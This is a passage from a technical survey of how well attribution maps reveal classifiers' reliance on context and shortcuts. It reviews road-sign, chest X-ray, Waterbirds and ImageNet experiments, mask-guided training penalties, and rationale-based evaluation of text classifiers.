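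| Participants saw | Normal network, not told of possible shortcuts | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had TCAV and a warning about shortcuts rejected the shortcut network. Those who saw the maps rated it one point lower than the normal network, but their median rating of 3 meant they were undecided, and a warning did not lower it. TCAV's advantage also depends on someone thinking to test for the right concept, and it did not work well on the blur either.

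### Road signs in typical and random surroundings

Most worries about context concern ordinary scenery rather than a foreign object such as a tag. Sielemann and colleagues rendered road signs by computer, which let them change how the scenery related to the signs while keeping the rest of the process the same. In their correlated datasets, each sign stands where German traffic rules make it most likely to appear, which may be a town, the countryside, or either. In the uncorrelated datasets, the program picks the surroundings at random from 70 urban and 70 natural scenes.

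They combined both arrangements with three levels of camera variation. At the lowest level, the camera faces the sign directly. At the medium and high levels, it turns randomly from side to side, with standard deviations of 13.3 and 26.6 degrees respectively, and tilts by smaller random amounts in the other directions. This gives six datasets, each with 82 kinds of sign and 500 training and 600 test pictures per kind. They trained three networks on each dataset: ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Tiny (two sizes of a fairly modern convolutional design) and the older ResNet50.

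For attribution, they used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by hiding random combinations of patches. Each picture had 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. All the maps come from the same 16,400 test pictures, which show signs from the front in their typical surroundings, so differences in object size cannot explain differences between training sets. The next table gives the context share in per cent, calculated as one minus the published object share. Each cell gives the Kernel SHAP figure first, then the Grad-CAM figure.

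| Training surroundings, camera variation | ConvNeXt-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, none | 34.1 / 45.3 | 36.4 / 18.5 | 25.8 / 8.2 |
| Typical, none | 36.7 / 41.3 | 38.1 / 31.3 | 26.9 / 9.6 |
| Random, medium | 34.6 / 37.3 | 36.4 / 18.4 | 26.4 / 8.6 |
| Typical, medium | 36.7 / 41.2 | 37.5 / 29.9 | 27.0 / 8.0 |
| Random, high | 35.6 / 43.9 | 35.7 / 15.6 | 26.3 / 8.0 |
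| Typical, high | 36.1 / 48.9 | 37.1 / 23.3 | 26.0 / 8.4 |

(The paper describes the denominator of the object share once as the sum of absolute scores and once as the sum of positive scores. One minus the object share is exactly the context share only in the latter case.)

Training with typical surroundings raised the context share in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The rise was at most 2.6 percentage points with Kernel SHAP, but 8 to 13 points with Grad-CAM for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Camera variation had no clear effect. Sielemann and colleagues had expected it to draw attention to the edges of the signs, but found only weak support for this in two of the networks trained with random surroundings.

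Comparing accuracy on signs in typical and random surroundings shows whether the networks had learned to use the scenery. Each cell below gives the two accuracies in that order, in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The test images had the same camera variation as the training images.

| Training surroundings, camera variation | ConvNeXt-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
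| Random, none | 99.88 / 99.83 | 99.85 / 99.80 | 99.81 / 99.77 |
| Typical, none | 99.89 / 99.80 | 99.86 / 99.75 | 99.83 / 99.74 |
| Random, medium | 99.84 / 99.84 | 99.82 / 99.82 | 99.75 / 99.77 |
| Typical, medium | 99.85 / 99.81 | 99.83 / 99.78 | 99.78 / 99.73 |
| Random, high | 99.34 / 99.38 | 99.28 / 99.31 | 99.15 / 99.21 |
| Typical, high | 99.35 / 99.30 | 99.31 / 99.24 | 99.19 / 99.20 |

In all nine pairs of networks, training with typical surroundings raised accuracy on typical test pictures by 0.01 to 0.04 points and lowered it on random ones by 0.01 to 0.08 points. A permutation test by Sielemann and colleagues gave a *p*-value of 0.0001 for the gain on typical pictures. The effects are tiny because the sign alone is nearly always enough to classify a picture, and the scenery can at best distinguish town from countryside. Still, these effects would be expected if every network trained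 with typical surroundings had learned to use the scenery a little.

The two tables together show both kinds of error. Networks trained with random surroundings could not have learned any link between scenery and sign, yet Kernel SHAP gave them context shares of 26% to 36%. For ConvNeXt-Small with a frontal camera, the share was 34.1% without the link and 36.7% with it, so most of the 36.7% did not reflect dependence on a learned association. The maps may not be at fault, since the sign's outline is useful evidence. The coarse patches can also put some of the sign's attribution outside the mask.

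Attribution failed to detect the dependence in the three comparisons where the context share fell after training with typical surroundings. The largest fall, from 45.3% to 41.3%, was in the Grad-CAM figures for ConvNeXt-Small with a frontal camera. The choice of pictures does not explain this fall, because the 95% intervals are no wider than ±0.7 points. Variation between training runs might explain it, and the extra runs cannot rule this out because they were used only to measure accuracy.

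A fixed threshold would fail here. If a context share above 30% under Kernel SHAP counted as suspicious, every ConvNeXt would be suspect and every ResNet50 would pass, whatever surroundings they had trained with. The methods also rank the networks differently. Sielemann and colleagues report that context shares rise with the number of trainable parameters. This holds for Grad-CAM, but under Kernel SHAP, ConvNeXt-Tiny has a higher share than the larger ConvNeXt-Small in all six conditions.

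They also suggest that ResNet50 could not get much help from the scenery, since its context share hardly changed. The accuracies give little support for this. ResNet50's gain on typical pictures plus its loss on random ones is 0.05 to 0.07 points, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for ConvNeXt-Small and 0.05 to 0.10 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. ResNet50 may depend on the scenery about as much as ConvNeXt-Small does, even though its context share changed little.

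The task affected the Kernel SHAP shares more than the scenery did. Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on 25 signs of a single shape, with typical surroundings and medium camera variation, and compared them with the networks trained on all 82 signs. For ConvNeXt-Small, the context share fell from 35.3% to 31.2% on circular signs, from 41.8% to 34.4% on triangular ones, and from 27.8% to 24.7% on rectangular ones. Across the three networks, the falls ranged from 2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. This fits their explanation that networks use outlines when shapes vary, but the single-shape networks also had fewer classes and 12,500 training pictures instead of 41,000, and either difference could have contributed.

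Sielemann and colleagues conclude that the context share reflects the training data and the task as well as the quality of what a network has learned. Training with typical surroundings mostly raised the share, but it also made the networks slightly more accurate on typical test pictures. Varied sign shapes also raised the share. They recommend finding the reason for a high context share before treating it as a defect, and they expect accuracy to differ more on harder test pictures, with rain, fog or more occlusion.

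## Training classifiers to place attribution on the object

Comparing networks that are already trained, as in the road-sign experiments, shows only whether attribution and context robustness tend to be correlated. Training allows a stronger test, because if the context share reflects what a network relies on, moving attribution onto the object should also raise accuracy when the context changes. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) argues that if an explanation faithfully describes a model's behaviour, constraining the explanation should change the behaviour too.

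A network may improve its attribution map without relying less on the context. A fair test therefore needs to measure accuracy on pictures with changed contexts, and to compute attribution with a method that was not used in training. It also needs to compare the network with others trained with the same masks but no attribution penalty, because showing a network where the object is could help by itself.

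### Penalties on gradients and activations

The best-known penalty comes from *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), usually shortened to RRR. It adds up the squared gradients outside the mask:

penalty = sum over pixels outside the mask of [ ∂/∂*x*ᵢ (sum over classes of log *p*(class)) ]²

Training then minimises the classification loss plus *λ* times this penalty. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) repeats the inventors' advice to choose *λ* so that the two terms have the same order of magnitude.

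Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, compared RRR with several alternatives. One of these, GradMask, penalises the gradient of the difference between two classes' logits, so it works only for two-class problems. If *p* is the predicted probability of one class, the gradient that RRR penalises equals (1 − 2*p*) times the gradient of the logit difference. The two penalties therefore differ most at *p* = 0.5, when the network is least certain. At that point the RRR penalty is zero, however strongly the context affects the logit difference, while GradMask still applies in full.

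Both penalties share a weakness of all gradients, which describe only the effects of small changes. Suppose a network adds 1 to the "waterbird" score for anything it recognises as water and subtracts 1 for anything it recognises as forest. Slightly altering the water doesn't change the score, so the penalty is zero, but replacing the water with forest lowers the score by 2.

Viviano and colleagues' own method, ActDiff, matches activations instead. It runs the network on the original picture and on a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises the distance between the activations *o* in a late layer:

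loss = classification loss + *λ* · ‖*o*(original) − *o*(shuffled copy)‖

The shuffling is new each time, so the network cannot learn a fixed pattern. But it preserves the average brightness of the context, so ActDiff does not discourage the network from using it. An adversarial variant trains a second network to tell from the classifier's activations whether the picture was shuffled, while the classifier is trained to prevent this. As a control, Viviano and colleagues trained a classifier only on the shuffled copies and tested it on unshuffled pictures. RRR and GradMask train on attribution, while ActDiff, the adversarial variant and the control use the same masks without attribution.

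### Crosses and chest X-rays

The first experiments used artificial pictures containing one or two crosses, and the network had to tell how many there were. In the training pictures, a small box appeared in one bottom corner when there was one cross and in the other when there were two, so the network could get the answer from the box alone. In the validation and test pictures, the corners were swapped.

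Viviano and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random positive picture than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary network scored 0 because it had learned to use only the box. The methods that used masks all prevented this, although training with GradMask and RRR was unstable and never reached the best performance. Across training runs, AUC and the overlap between attribution and the crosses rose together. The classifier trained on shuffled copies was an exception, since it did well while its maps still highlighted the box.

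The X-ray experiments used less obvious shortcuts. In the site experiment, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. During training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from NIH, and the test set reversed this. The mask was a circle that removed the edges of the image, where the sites differed, rather than an outline of the heart. In the view experiment, networks had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set had X-rays taken in the same direction, either front to back or back to front. The test set again reversed the association. The masks were boxes experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

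The table gives averages over ten training runs of a ResNet-18. Overlap is the IoU between the mask and the pixels that integrated gradients scores highest, taking as many pixels as the mask contains. None of the methods trained on integrated gradients.

| Training method | Site: AUC | Site: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
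| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial variant | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In the site experiment, GradMask raised both AUC and overlap. The gain in AUC was modest, about twice its standard error, while the gain in overlap was far larger than the variation between runs. In the view experiment, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02, which means the share of top-scoring pixels inside the boxes fell from roughly 10% to 4%. The paper's table and conclusion both show this fall, although one sentence describes a slight rise. Across the six methods, the correlation between AUC and overlap is 0.49 for the site experiment and −0.12 for the view experiment. Six methods are too few to conclude much from either correlation, but neither experiment shows the clear relationship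 found with the crosses.

The measured change in overlap also depends on the attribution method. For the classifier trained on shuffled copies in the site experiment, overlap rose when measured with integrated gradients but fell slightly when measured with plain gradients or occlusion.

GradMask raised AUC in the view experiment from the ordinary network's 0.20 to 0.49, so it removed much of the harm from the misleading view. Viviano and colleagues count the result as a failure because guessing does as well. The network trained with GradMask may have learned nothing useful, or it may have learned real signs of pneumonia that a weaker shortcut cancelled out. AUC on a reversed test set can't distinguish these cases because it depends on both the network's skill and its reliance on context.

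ActDiff's result has a similar problem. When view and disease were unrelated in both training and testing, its AUC was 0.60, lower than the 0.68 it reached after training with the shortcut. A network that ignored the view should not do better after misleading training. Viviano and colleagues chose each method's settings and best training epoch using a validation set with the same reversed association as the test set. This may have favoured networks that happened to benefit from the view when the association was reversed. If so, the AUC overstates ActDiff's robustness to context, and the low overlap correctly indicates that it still relies on context. Testing the same networks on pictures where view and disease are unrelated would show whether this is the case.

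Some methods that use masks also lowered AUC when there was no shortcut to remove. In the pneumonia data without the view association, AUC was 0.76 with ordinary training, 0.60 with ActDiff, 0.50 with shuffled copies, and 0.75 with both GradMask and RRR.

Viviano and colleagues now doubt that saliency maps are a good way to diagnose overfitting, and they suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be located in a particular part of the image. That fits the view experiment, where the two views differed in the lungs as well as the shoulders. They also note that masking does not address shortcuts inside the mask, and that filters a network learns there can respond to similar features outside it. Results varied a lot between runs, especially with shuffled copies. The experiments used small medical datasets with large shifts, so they do not claim that attribution and generalisation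 are unrelated elsewhere. They add that methods without masks might show a closer relationship.

### Core risk minimisation

Singla and colleagues, who introduced relative core sensitivity (RCS), also proposed a training method called core risk minimisation. It minimises the classification loss on pictures with random noise outside the object:

minimise the average of loss( *f*(*x* + *z* · (1 − *c*)), label )

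where *z* is the noise and *c* is the object mask, with 1 for object pixels and 0 elsewhere. If nobody knows where the object is, setting *c* to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. Singla and colleagues wanted this option because context is sometimes the only evidence. A flame can hide the match that it burns on, for instance, but still shows that there is one.

Networks overfitted to the noise, so Singla and colleagues left some randomly chosen batches unaltered. They also tried penalising gradients outside the object, both alone and combined with the noise. They trained ResNet-50s on the million images of Salient ImageNet-1M, four times with each method.

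| Training | Unaltered pictures | Noise outside the object | Noise on the object | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| With noise outside the object | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| With gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| With both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

Only the gradient penalty trains on attribution, and by itself it barely changed RCS. One reason may be that it uses the gradient of the classification loss, which shrinks as the network becomes confident. For two classes, this gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. The penalty squares the gradient, so at *p* = 0.99 it is 10,000 times weaker than the same penalty on the logit difference.

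The combination did best, but its 4.6-point advantage over noise alone is uncertain because the noise-only runs had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. More importantly, the test used the same kind of noise as the training, and a network can learn to tolerate noise around an object while still depending on an ordinary beach or forest. The main results include no measure of attribution after training, so they are evidence that mask-guided training can improve performance on one behavioural test, but not that attribution improves with it.

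### Guidance with boxes and masks

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained on bounding boxes, which cost much less than outlines. A box also contains some context, so an earlier loss that pushes the map to be uniform inside the box would force attribution onto that context as well. RRR discourages attribution outside the box but doesn't encourage it inside. The paper's energy loss is the negative of the object share of positive attribution, which doesn't depend on how the attribution is spread inside the box.

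Rao and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy with Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture shows a bird in its matching scene but the test pictures mix birds and scenes evenly. They reported that boxes for a small number of pictures were enough to improve accuracy on the shifted test set. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations – A Reproducibility Study* confirmed most of the original work. The energy loss directly optimises the object share, so of the two, only accuracy is a separate measurement here. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) applied the same idea to LRP, optimising its relevance scores to make networks robust to background bias.

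A newer method checks attribution independently. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, divide each picture into 50 regions and search for a small set *S* that scores highly on

*F*(*S*) = *p*(only *S* visible) + 1 − *p*(*S* hidden)

where *p* is the probability of the correct class. If the most important region lies off the object, training reduces its score. A further penalty applies to lower-ranked regions off the object that still add to the score. This differs from a gradient penalty because the network has to give a different output when a region is visible or hidden. The method therefore trains on a behavioural test as much as on a map.

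Chen and colleagues tested the trained networks with the pointing game, using RISE and a gradient-based method that had played no part in the training. Attribution moved towards the object in five of six comparisons. For a ResNet-101, pointing accuracy with Grad-CAM rose from 37.9% to 48.9%. They also trained control networks that used the same masks only to remove or swap backgrounds. Their method had the highest average accuracy but won only three of the six direct comparisons.

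These accuracies were measured on ordinary pictures, so they give little evidence of how the classifiers perform when the context changes. Chen and colleagues do not claim that better alignment proves less reliance on the background. In some of their results, better attribution came with lower accuracy. For example, when they trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-S with an older method that suppresses attribution outside the mask, pointing accuracy rose from 87% to 91% while classification accuracy fell from 79% to 70%.

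### Context-regularised cross-entropy

*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) gives the most complete recent comparison. Setpal and Liu begin by pointing out that a penalty on a single-class map can fall to zero without any change in the classifier's behaviour. Suppose the water contributes 3 to the "waterbird" logit and 1 to the "landbird" logit. If training subtracts 3 from both contributions, the "waterbird" map shows nothing on the water, but the contributions still differ by 2, so the probabilities are the same.

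Their solution is to explain the difference between two classes. They use HiResCAM, which skips Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients, as Layer-CAM does, and they subtract the rival class's map from the true class's map. Standard cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, rewards any positive difference. The new loss counts every contribution from the context as harmful, whichever class it favours. With two classes, and contributions *o* from the object and *c* from a single context cell to the logit difference, the losses are

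standard: log(1 + exp(−*o* − *c*))

context-regularised: log(1 + exp(−*o* + |*c*|))

| Contributions | Standard loss | Context-regularised loss |
|---|---|---|
| *o* = 3, *c* = 2 | 0.007 | 0.313 |
| *o* = 3, *c* = 0 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| *o* = 3, *c* = −2 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

Helpful context lowers the standard loss but raises the new one, so the network does best when the context contributes nothing. The method needs masks only during training.

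Setpal and Liu compared it with other methods on Waterbirds-100, using a ResNet-50 with maps of 7 by 7 cells. GALS trains the classifier so that its Grad-CAM maps match those from a vision-language model. Causal Feature Alignment and context masking use object masks to alter the image or the network's internal features, without an attribution penalty.

| Training method | Trains on attribution | Matching scenes | Changed scenes | Context share |
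|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | No | 98.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| GALS | Yes | 97.5% | 54.5% | 36.2% |
| Energy loss | Yes | 96.4% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| Context masking | No | 91.2% | 61.7% | 22.5% |
| Causal Feature Alignment | No | 93.4% | 72.7% | 17.1% |
| Context-regularised cross-entropy | Yes | 94.4% | 73.3% | 12.9% |

These results are good evidence that attribution and context robustness can improve together. The rank correlation between context share and accuracy on changed scenes is −0.94. The last row is not an independent check, because the context share uses the same kind of map as the new loss. But context masking and Causal Feature Alignment did not train on maps, and both still lowered the context share and raised accuracy.

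The energy loss is the exception, since it improved accuracy but raised the context share. This may be partly because it penalises only positive attribution, whereas Setpal and Liu's share counts absolute values. With finer maps of 14 by 14 cells, the energy loss lowered the share and was no longer an exception. Setpal and Liu left the rival attribution penalties at their default strength, so tuning them might have given better results.

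A classifier with a low context share can still rely on context. With the finer maps, context-regularised training reduced the context share to 9.5%, but accuracy still fell from 94.4% on matching scenes to 79.1% on changed ones. As in CLIP's final block, the cells over the bird may already contain information about the water around it.

On larger tasks, accuracy changed little even when attribution changed a lot. For classifiers trained on ImageNet and tested on new backgrounds, the context share fell from 31.8% to 14.9%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 75.8%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about one percentage point.

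Hard ImageNet, which has 15 context-heavy classes, shows the clearest change in behaviour and the largest drawback. The third column gives accuracy after the object is replaced with grey, so lower is better. RFS is measured at the weaker of two noise levels.

| Training method | Object present | Object greyed out | RFS | Context share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 95.8% | 82.4% | −0.21 | 68.5% |
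| GALS | 95.9% | 80.9% | −0.18 | 63.6% |
| Energy loss | 95.9% | 77.6% | −0.11 | 57.2% |
| Causal Feature Alignment | 96.0% | 82.1% | −0.20 | 57.2% |
| Context-regularised cross-entropy | 91.4% | 50.1% | +0.10 | 35.9% |

The new loss lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 4.4 points. With finer maps it lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, but gave an RFS of +0.17 and an accuracy of 37.1% with the object greyed out. Guessing would give 6.7%, so the network could still often identify the class without the object, although a grey silhouette reveals the object's shape. Setpal and Liu connect the large drop in accuracy on unaltered pictures with the small size of the objects, which fill only 14% of the picture on average. Context is also most useful as evidence when objects are small.

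Causal Feature Alignment lowered the context share by 11 points, as much as the energy loss did, but hardly changed the behavioural measures, RFS and accuracy with the object greyed out. With finer maps, the context share fell by 19 points and accuracy with the object greyed out did not fall. The same method had agreed well with the behavioural test on Waterbirds, so agreement on one dataset does not guarantee agreement on another.

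Setpal and Liu also found examples in which a network trained with GALS had single-class maps that highlighted the object, while maps of the difference between classes showed that the network was using the context to choose the label. They blame single-class maps for the weak results of older methods on tasks with many classes. That is plausible, but the examples don't show how often the two kinds of map disagree.

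Setpal and Liu's method relies on the spatial layout of convolutional networks and doesn't extend naturally to transformers. They describe it as tolerant of imperfect masks. Badly distorted masks lowered accuracy on changed scenes by less than a point on Waterbirds, but on the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds against varying backgrounds, the same distortion reduced the gain over standard training from 6.0 points to 0.7.

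### Changing the training pictures instead

The experiment can also be run in reverse, by changing the training pictures to make a network robust and then checking whether attribution shifts to the object. *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning* (2022) did this with networks that learn to place pictures of similar things close together. Training with altered backgrounds raised a size-corrected score for attribution on the object. The training did not use attribution, so it did not reward the networks for producing good-looking maps. *AIM Amending Inherent Interpretability via Self Supervised Masking* (2025) uses a similar design. Its networks learn to mask their own internal features without object annotations, and the object's share of positive attribution rose.

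*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* also trains without attribution. For each new training picture, it picks one of the misleading attributes at random, such as water or land, and then a background with that attribute, so that the background no longer predicts the label.

Swapping backgrounds in the training pictures can work better than an attribution penalty when the new pictures resemble the test pictures. When Setpal and Liu added a copy of each Waterbirds picture with the bird in a scene from the other class, standard training reached 90.6% accuracy on changed scenes, compared with 73.3% for their own loss without the copies. But the same procedure lowered the accuracy of standard training from 81.5% to 43.0% on the hardest version of Spawrious, and by two points on ImageNet pictures with new backgrounds. Setpal and Liu suggest that swapping covers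 only the combinations of object and context available in the training set, whereas a penalty on context contributions does not depend on which contexts appear later.

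## Measuring reliance in text and tabular classifiers

Researchers can swap the background in a bird photo because a mask marks where the bird ends. A film review or a row of customer data has no such boundary, so people have to decide in some other way which parts of the input the label should depend on.

For text, the usual substitute for the object region is a rationale, the set of words that people marked as evidence for the label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets with rationales, including film reviews, reports of medical trials and multiple-choice questions. In a table, the object region becomes the set of columns known to cause or define the label. For example, if the label is whether a parcel is oversized, its length, width and height are the object region, and the courier's name is context.

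### Marked words in place of a mask

The evidence-word share is the object share with marked words in place of object pixels:

evidence-word share = (sum of scores on marked words) / (sum of scores on all words)

People agree less about which words count as evidence than about the outline of a gull in a photo. On six of the ERASER datasets, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators also often mark only enough words to justify the label, rather than all the words that support it. If a review contains "superb" and "wonderful" and the annotator marked only "superb", a classifier that uses both gets a lower attribution share, even though both words support the label. To address this, DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete annotations for some of the test sets.

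The share expected from a uniform map also differs greatly between datasets. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports that the marked evidence words cover 46% of the text in SST, a collection of short film reviews, but 19% in a collection of hateful and offensive posts. An evidence-word share of 0.46 would therefore be no better than chance on the reviews but well above chance on the posts.

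The behavioural counterparts are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If *p* is the probability the classifier gives to a label,

comprehensiveness = *p*(whole text) − *p*(text without the marked words)

sufficiency = *p*(whole text) − *p*(marked words only)

High comprehensiveness means removing the marked words lowers the probability a lot. Sufficiency is easy to misread because a value near zero means the marked words are enough by themselves.

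In the made-up review "Another superb Christmas film", an annotator marked the word "superb". A simple classifier adds up the words' scores and calculates the probability of "positive" as 1/(1 + exp(−total)). Only "superb" and "Christmas" have nonzero scores.

| Scores for "superb" and "Christmas" | Whole text | Without "superb" | "Superb" only | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Share, absolute scores |
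|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| +4, +2 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| +2, −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.46 | −0.15 | 0.67 |

The evidence-word share is the same in every row, but the behavioural measures differ. Doubling both scores nearly halves comprehensiveness because the probability is already close to 1, where it changes little. In the last row, "Christmas" counts against a positive review, so the probability rises when only "superb" remains, which makes sufficiency negative.

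Using the logit instead of the probability removes the effect of confidence. In the first row, removing "superb" lowers the logit by 2, and keeping only "superb" lowers it by 1. Dividing the first drop by the sum of the two gives 2/3, exactly the share. This works only when the words' scores add up to the total, which they would not if a word such as "not" came before "superb".

Negative sufficiency also occurs in trained networks. In an SST review cited by Kamp and colleagues, the marked words "the greatest family-oriented" got a higher probability of "positive" alone than in their sentence. They fine-tuned four small language models as classifiers on six datasets. BERT had positive sufficiency across the tasks, while the newer ModernBERT had negative sufficiency overall, so its confidence tended to rise when the unmarked words were removed. They conclude that sufficiency measures the effect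 of the unmarked words, and that one can learn little from it alone about how informative the marked ones are.

The leftover words often don't form a grammatical sentence, just as an image with a region removed doesn't look like a natural image. Kamp and colleagues got similar scores whether they deleted the unmarked words or masked them. This is mildly reassuring, but both edits leave a fragment unlike anything in the training data.

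DeYoung and colleagues use the same two formulas to check attribution methods, removing or keeping the words a method ranks highest instead of the words people marked. On the multiple-choice questions, LIME's scores agreed with the human marks slightly less than random scores did (average precision of 0.54 against 0.59). But removing LIME's top words lowered the classifier's probability by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.07 for random words, so the classifier apparently relied on words people had not marked. LIME has an advantage in this test because it fits its scores to the classifier's output on altered texts, but the gap is large. A low evidence-word share can therefore correctly describe the classifier.

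### Planted words

Text classifiers also use shortcuts. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) cite earlier findings in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that BERT largely ignores the text of a film review if it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". To test whether attribution would reveal such a shortcut, they planted artificial words in two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not.

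They planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single new word indicates the label. In the second, that word indicates the label only if a certain other word is also present. In the third, the order of two words determines the label, and neither word predicts it alone. The altered examples made each training set 20% larger.

Bastings and colleagues then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. On test texts in which only the planted words predicted the label, each of them was right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, the chance rate. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

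Their main measure is the fraction of the top-ranked words that are planted, using only the top word for the simplest shortcut and the top two for the others. This is rank accuracy with the planted words as the mask. The table gives the mean over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, calculated from their results, with the range in brackets. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word.

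| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, root sum of squares | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) |
| Gradient, plain mean | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) | 0.35 (0.20–0.60) |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline for most tests | 0.65 (0.47–0.99) | 0.88 (0.67–1.00) |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.83 (0.59–1.00) | 0.85 (0.66–1.00) |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM, so a method's success on one architecture is no reason to trust it on another. Testing only the simplest shortcut would also have hidden a weakness of gradient × input. In the LSTM, it found the planted word every time when the shortcut was a single word, but its score fell as low as 0.35 when the shortcut needed two words.

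The two gradient rows differ only in how they combine each word's gradient values into one number. A network represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the gradient has one value for each number in the list. Averaging these values lets positive and negative ones cancel, as happens across colour channels. Computing the gradient from the logit rather than the probability made little difference, except for integrated gradients.

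A score near 0.5 on a two-word shortcut can mean that a method reliably finds one word and misses the other. In the Wikipedia comments, the root-sum-of-squares gradient scored 0.54 for the LSTM on the shortcut that needed a second word, but a reader had to go down to the 26th-ranked word on average to find both, so someone looking at the highlights would see only one of them.

These scores don't include the false-alarm test that Adebayo and colleagues ran on images. In that test, maps marked a hospital tag even for networks that didn't rely on it. A planted word that is new to the vocabulary might also rank highly in a classifier that never learned to use it. Applying the methods to the classifiers trained on the original data would show whether this happens. The results also come from only one training run per classifier. They are good evidence that some popular settings miss simple shortcuts,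 but weaker evidence that a highlighted word is a shortcut.

### Training on marked evidence

As with image masks, researchers have trained text classifiers to place attribution on words that people marked, then measured accuracy on other datasets. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) penalised the distance between a model's word scores and the human marks. They compared three sources of scores: gradient × input, the attention weights in the last layer, and a second model trained to predict the marks. They trained on SST and tested on product, restaurant and longer film reviews. They also trained on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and tested on MNLI, another dataset for the same task.

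The table gives accuracy for the reviews and average F1 for the sentence pairs, as percentages, over three training runs. The penalty is the mean absolute difference, except in rows labelled with a different one.

| Training | SST | Product reviews | Restaurant reviews | Long film reviews | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient × input | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
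| Gradient × input, order only | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Second model | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

Accuracy on SST itself hardly changed, so testing only on data from the training source would have missed both the gains and the losses. The "order only" penalty requires marked words to score higher than unmarked ones, by any amount. It gave the best result on MNLI but lowered accuracy on all three new kinds of review.

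The gains are somewhat uncertain. Without marks, accuracy on the long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs. The ERASER version of that test set has only 200 reviews, so a gain of 5.7 points amounts to about 11 reviews. Joshi and colleagues compared 18 combinations of scores and penalties on each of four unfamiliar datasets. If the marks had no effect, about four of these 72 comparisons would still pass their significance test by chance.

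They also tested the classifiers on contrast sets, a closer equivalent of changing the object in a picture. A contrast set contains texts that people edited slightly so that the correct label changes, and a classifier passes only if it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. With gradient × input, the pass rate rose from 73.9% to 81.5% for film reviews. For sentence pairs it rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%, even though accuracy on the edited pairs rose by 8 points. The better MNLI score is therefore weak evidence that the classifier had learned to follow the evidence in each pair.

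Marks on individual texts may not be necessary. When Joshi and colleagues replaced them with a general list of emotional words, accuracy with gradient × input was the same on product reviews and within half a point on the other two kinds. Training may have taught the classifier which words usually carry sentiment, rather than where the evidence lies in a particular review.

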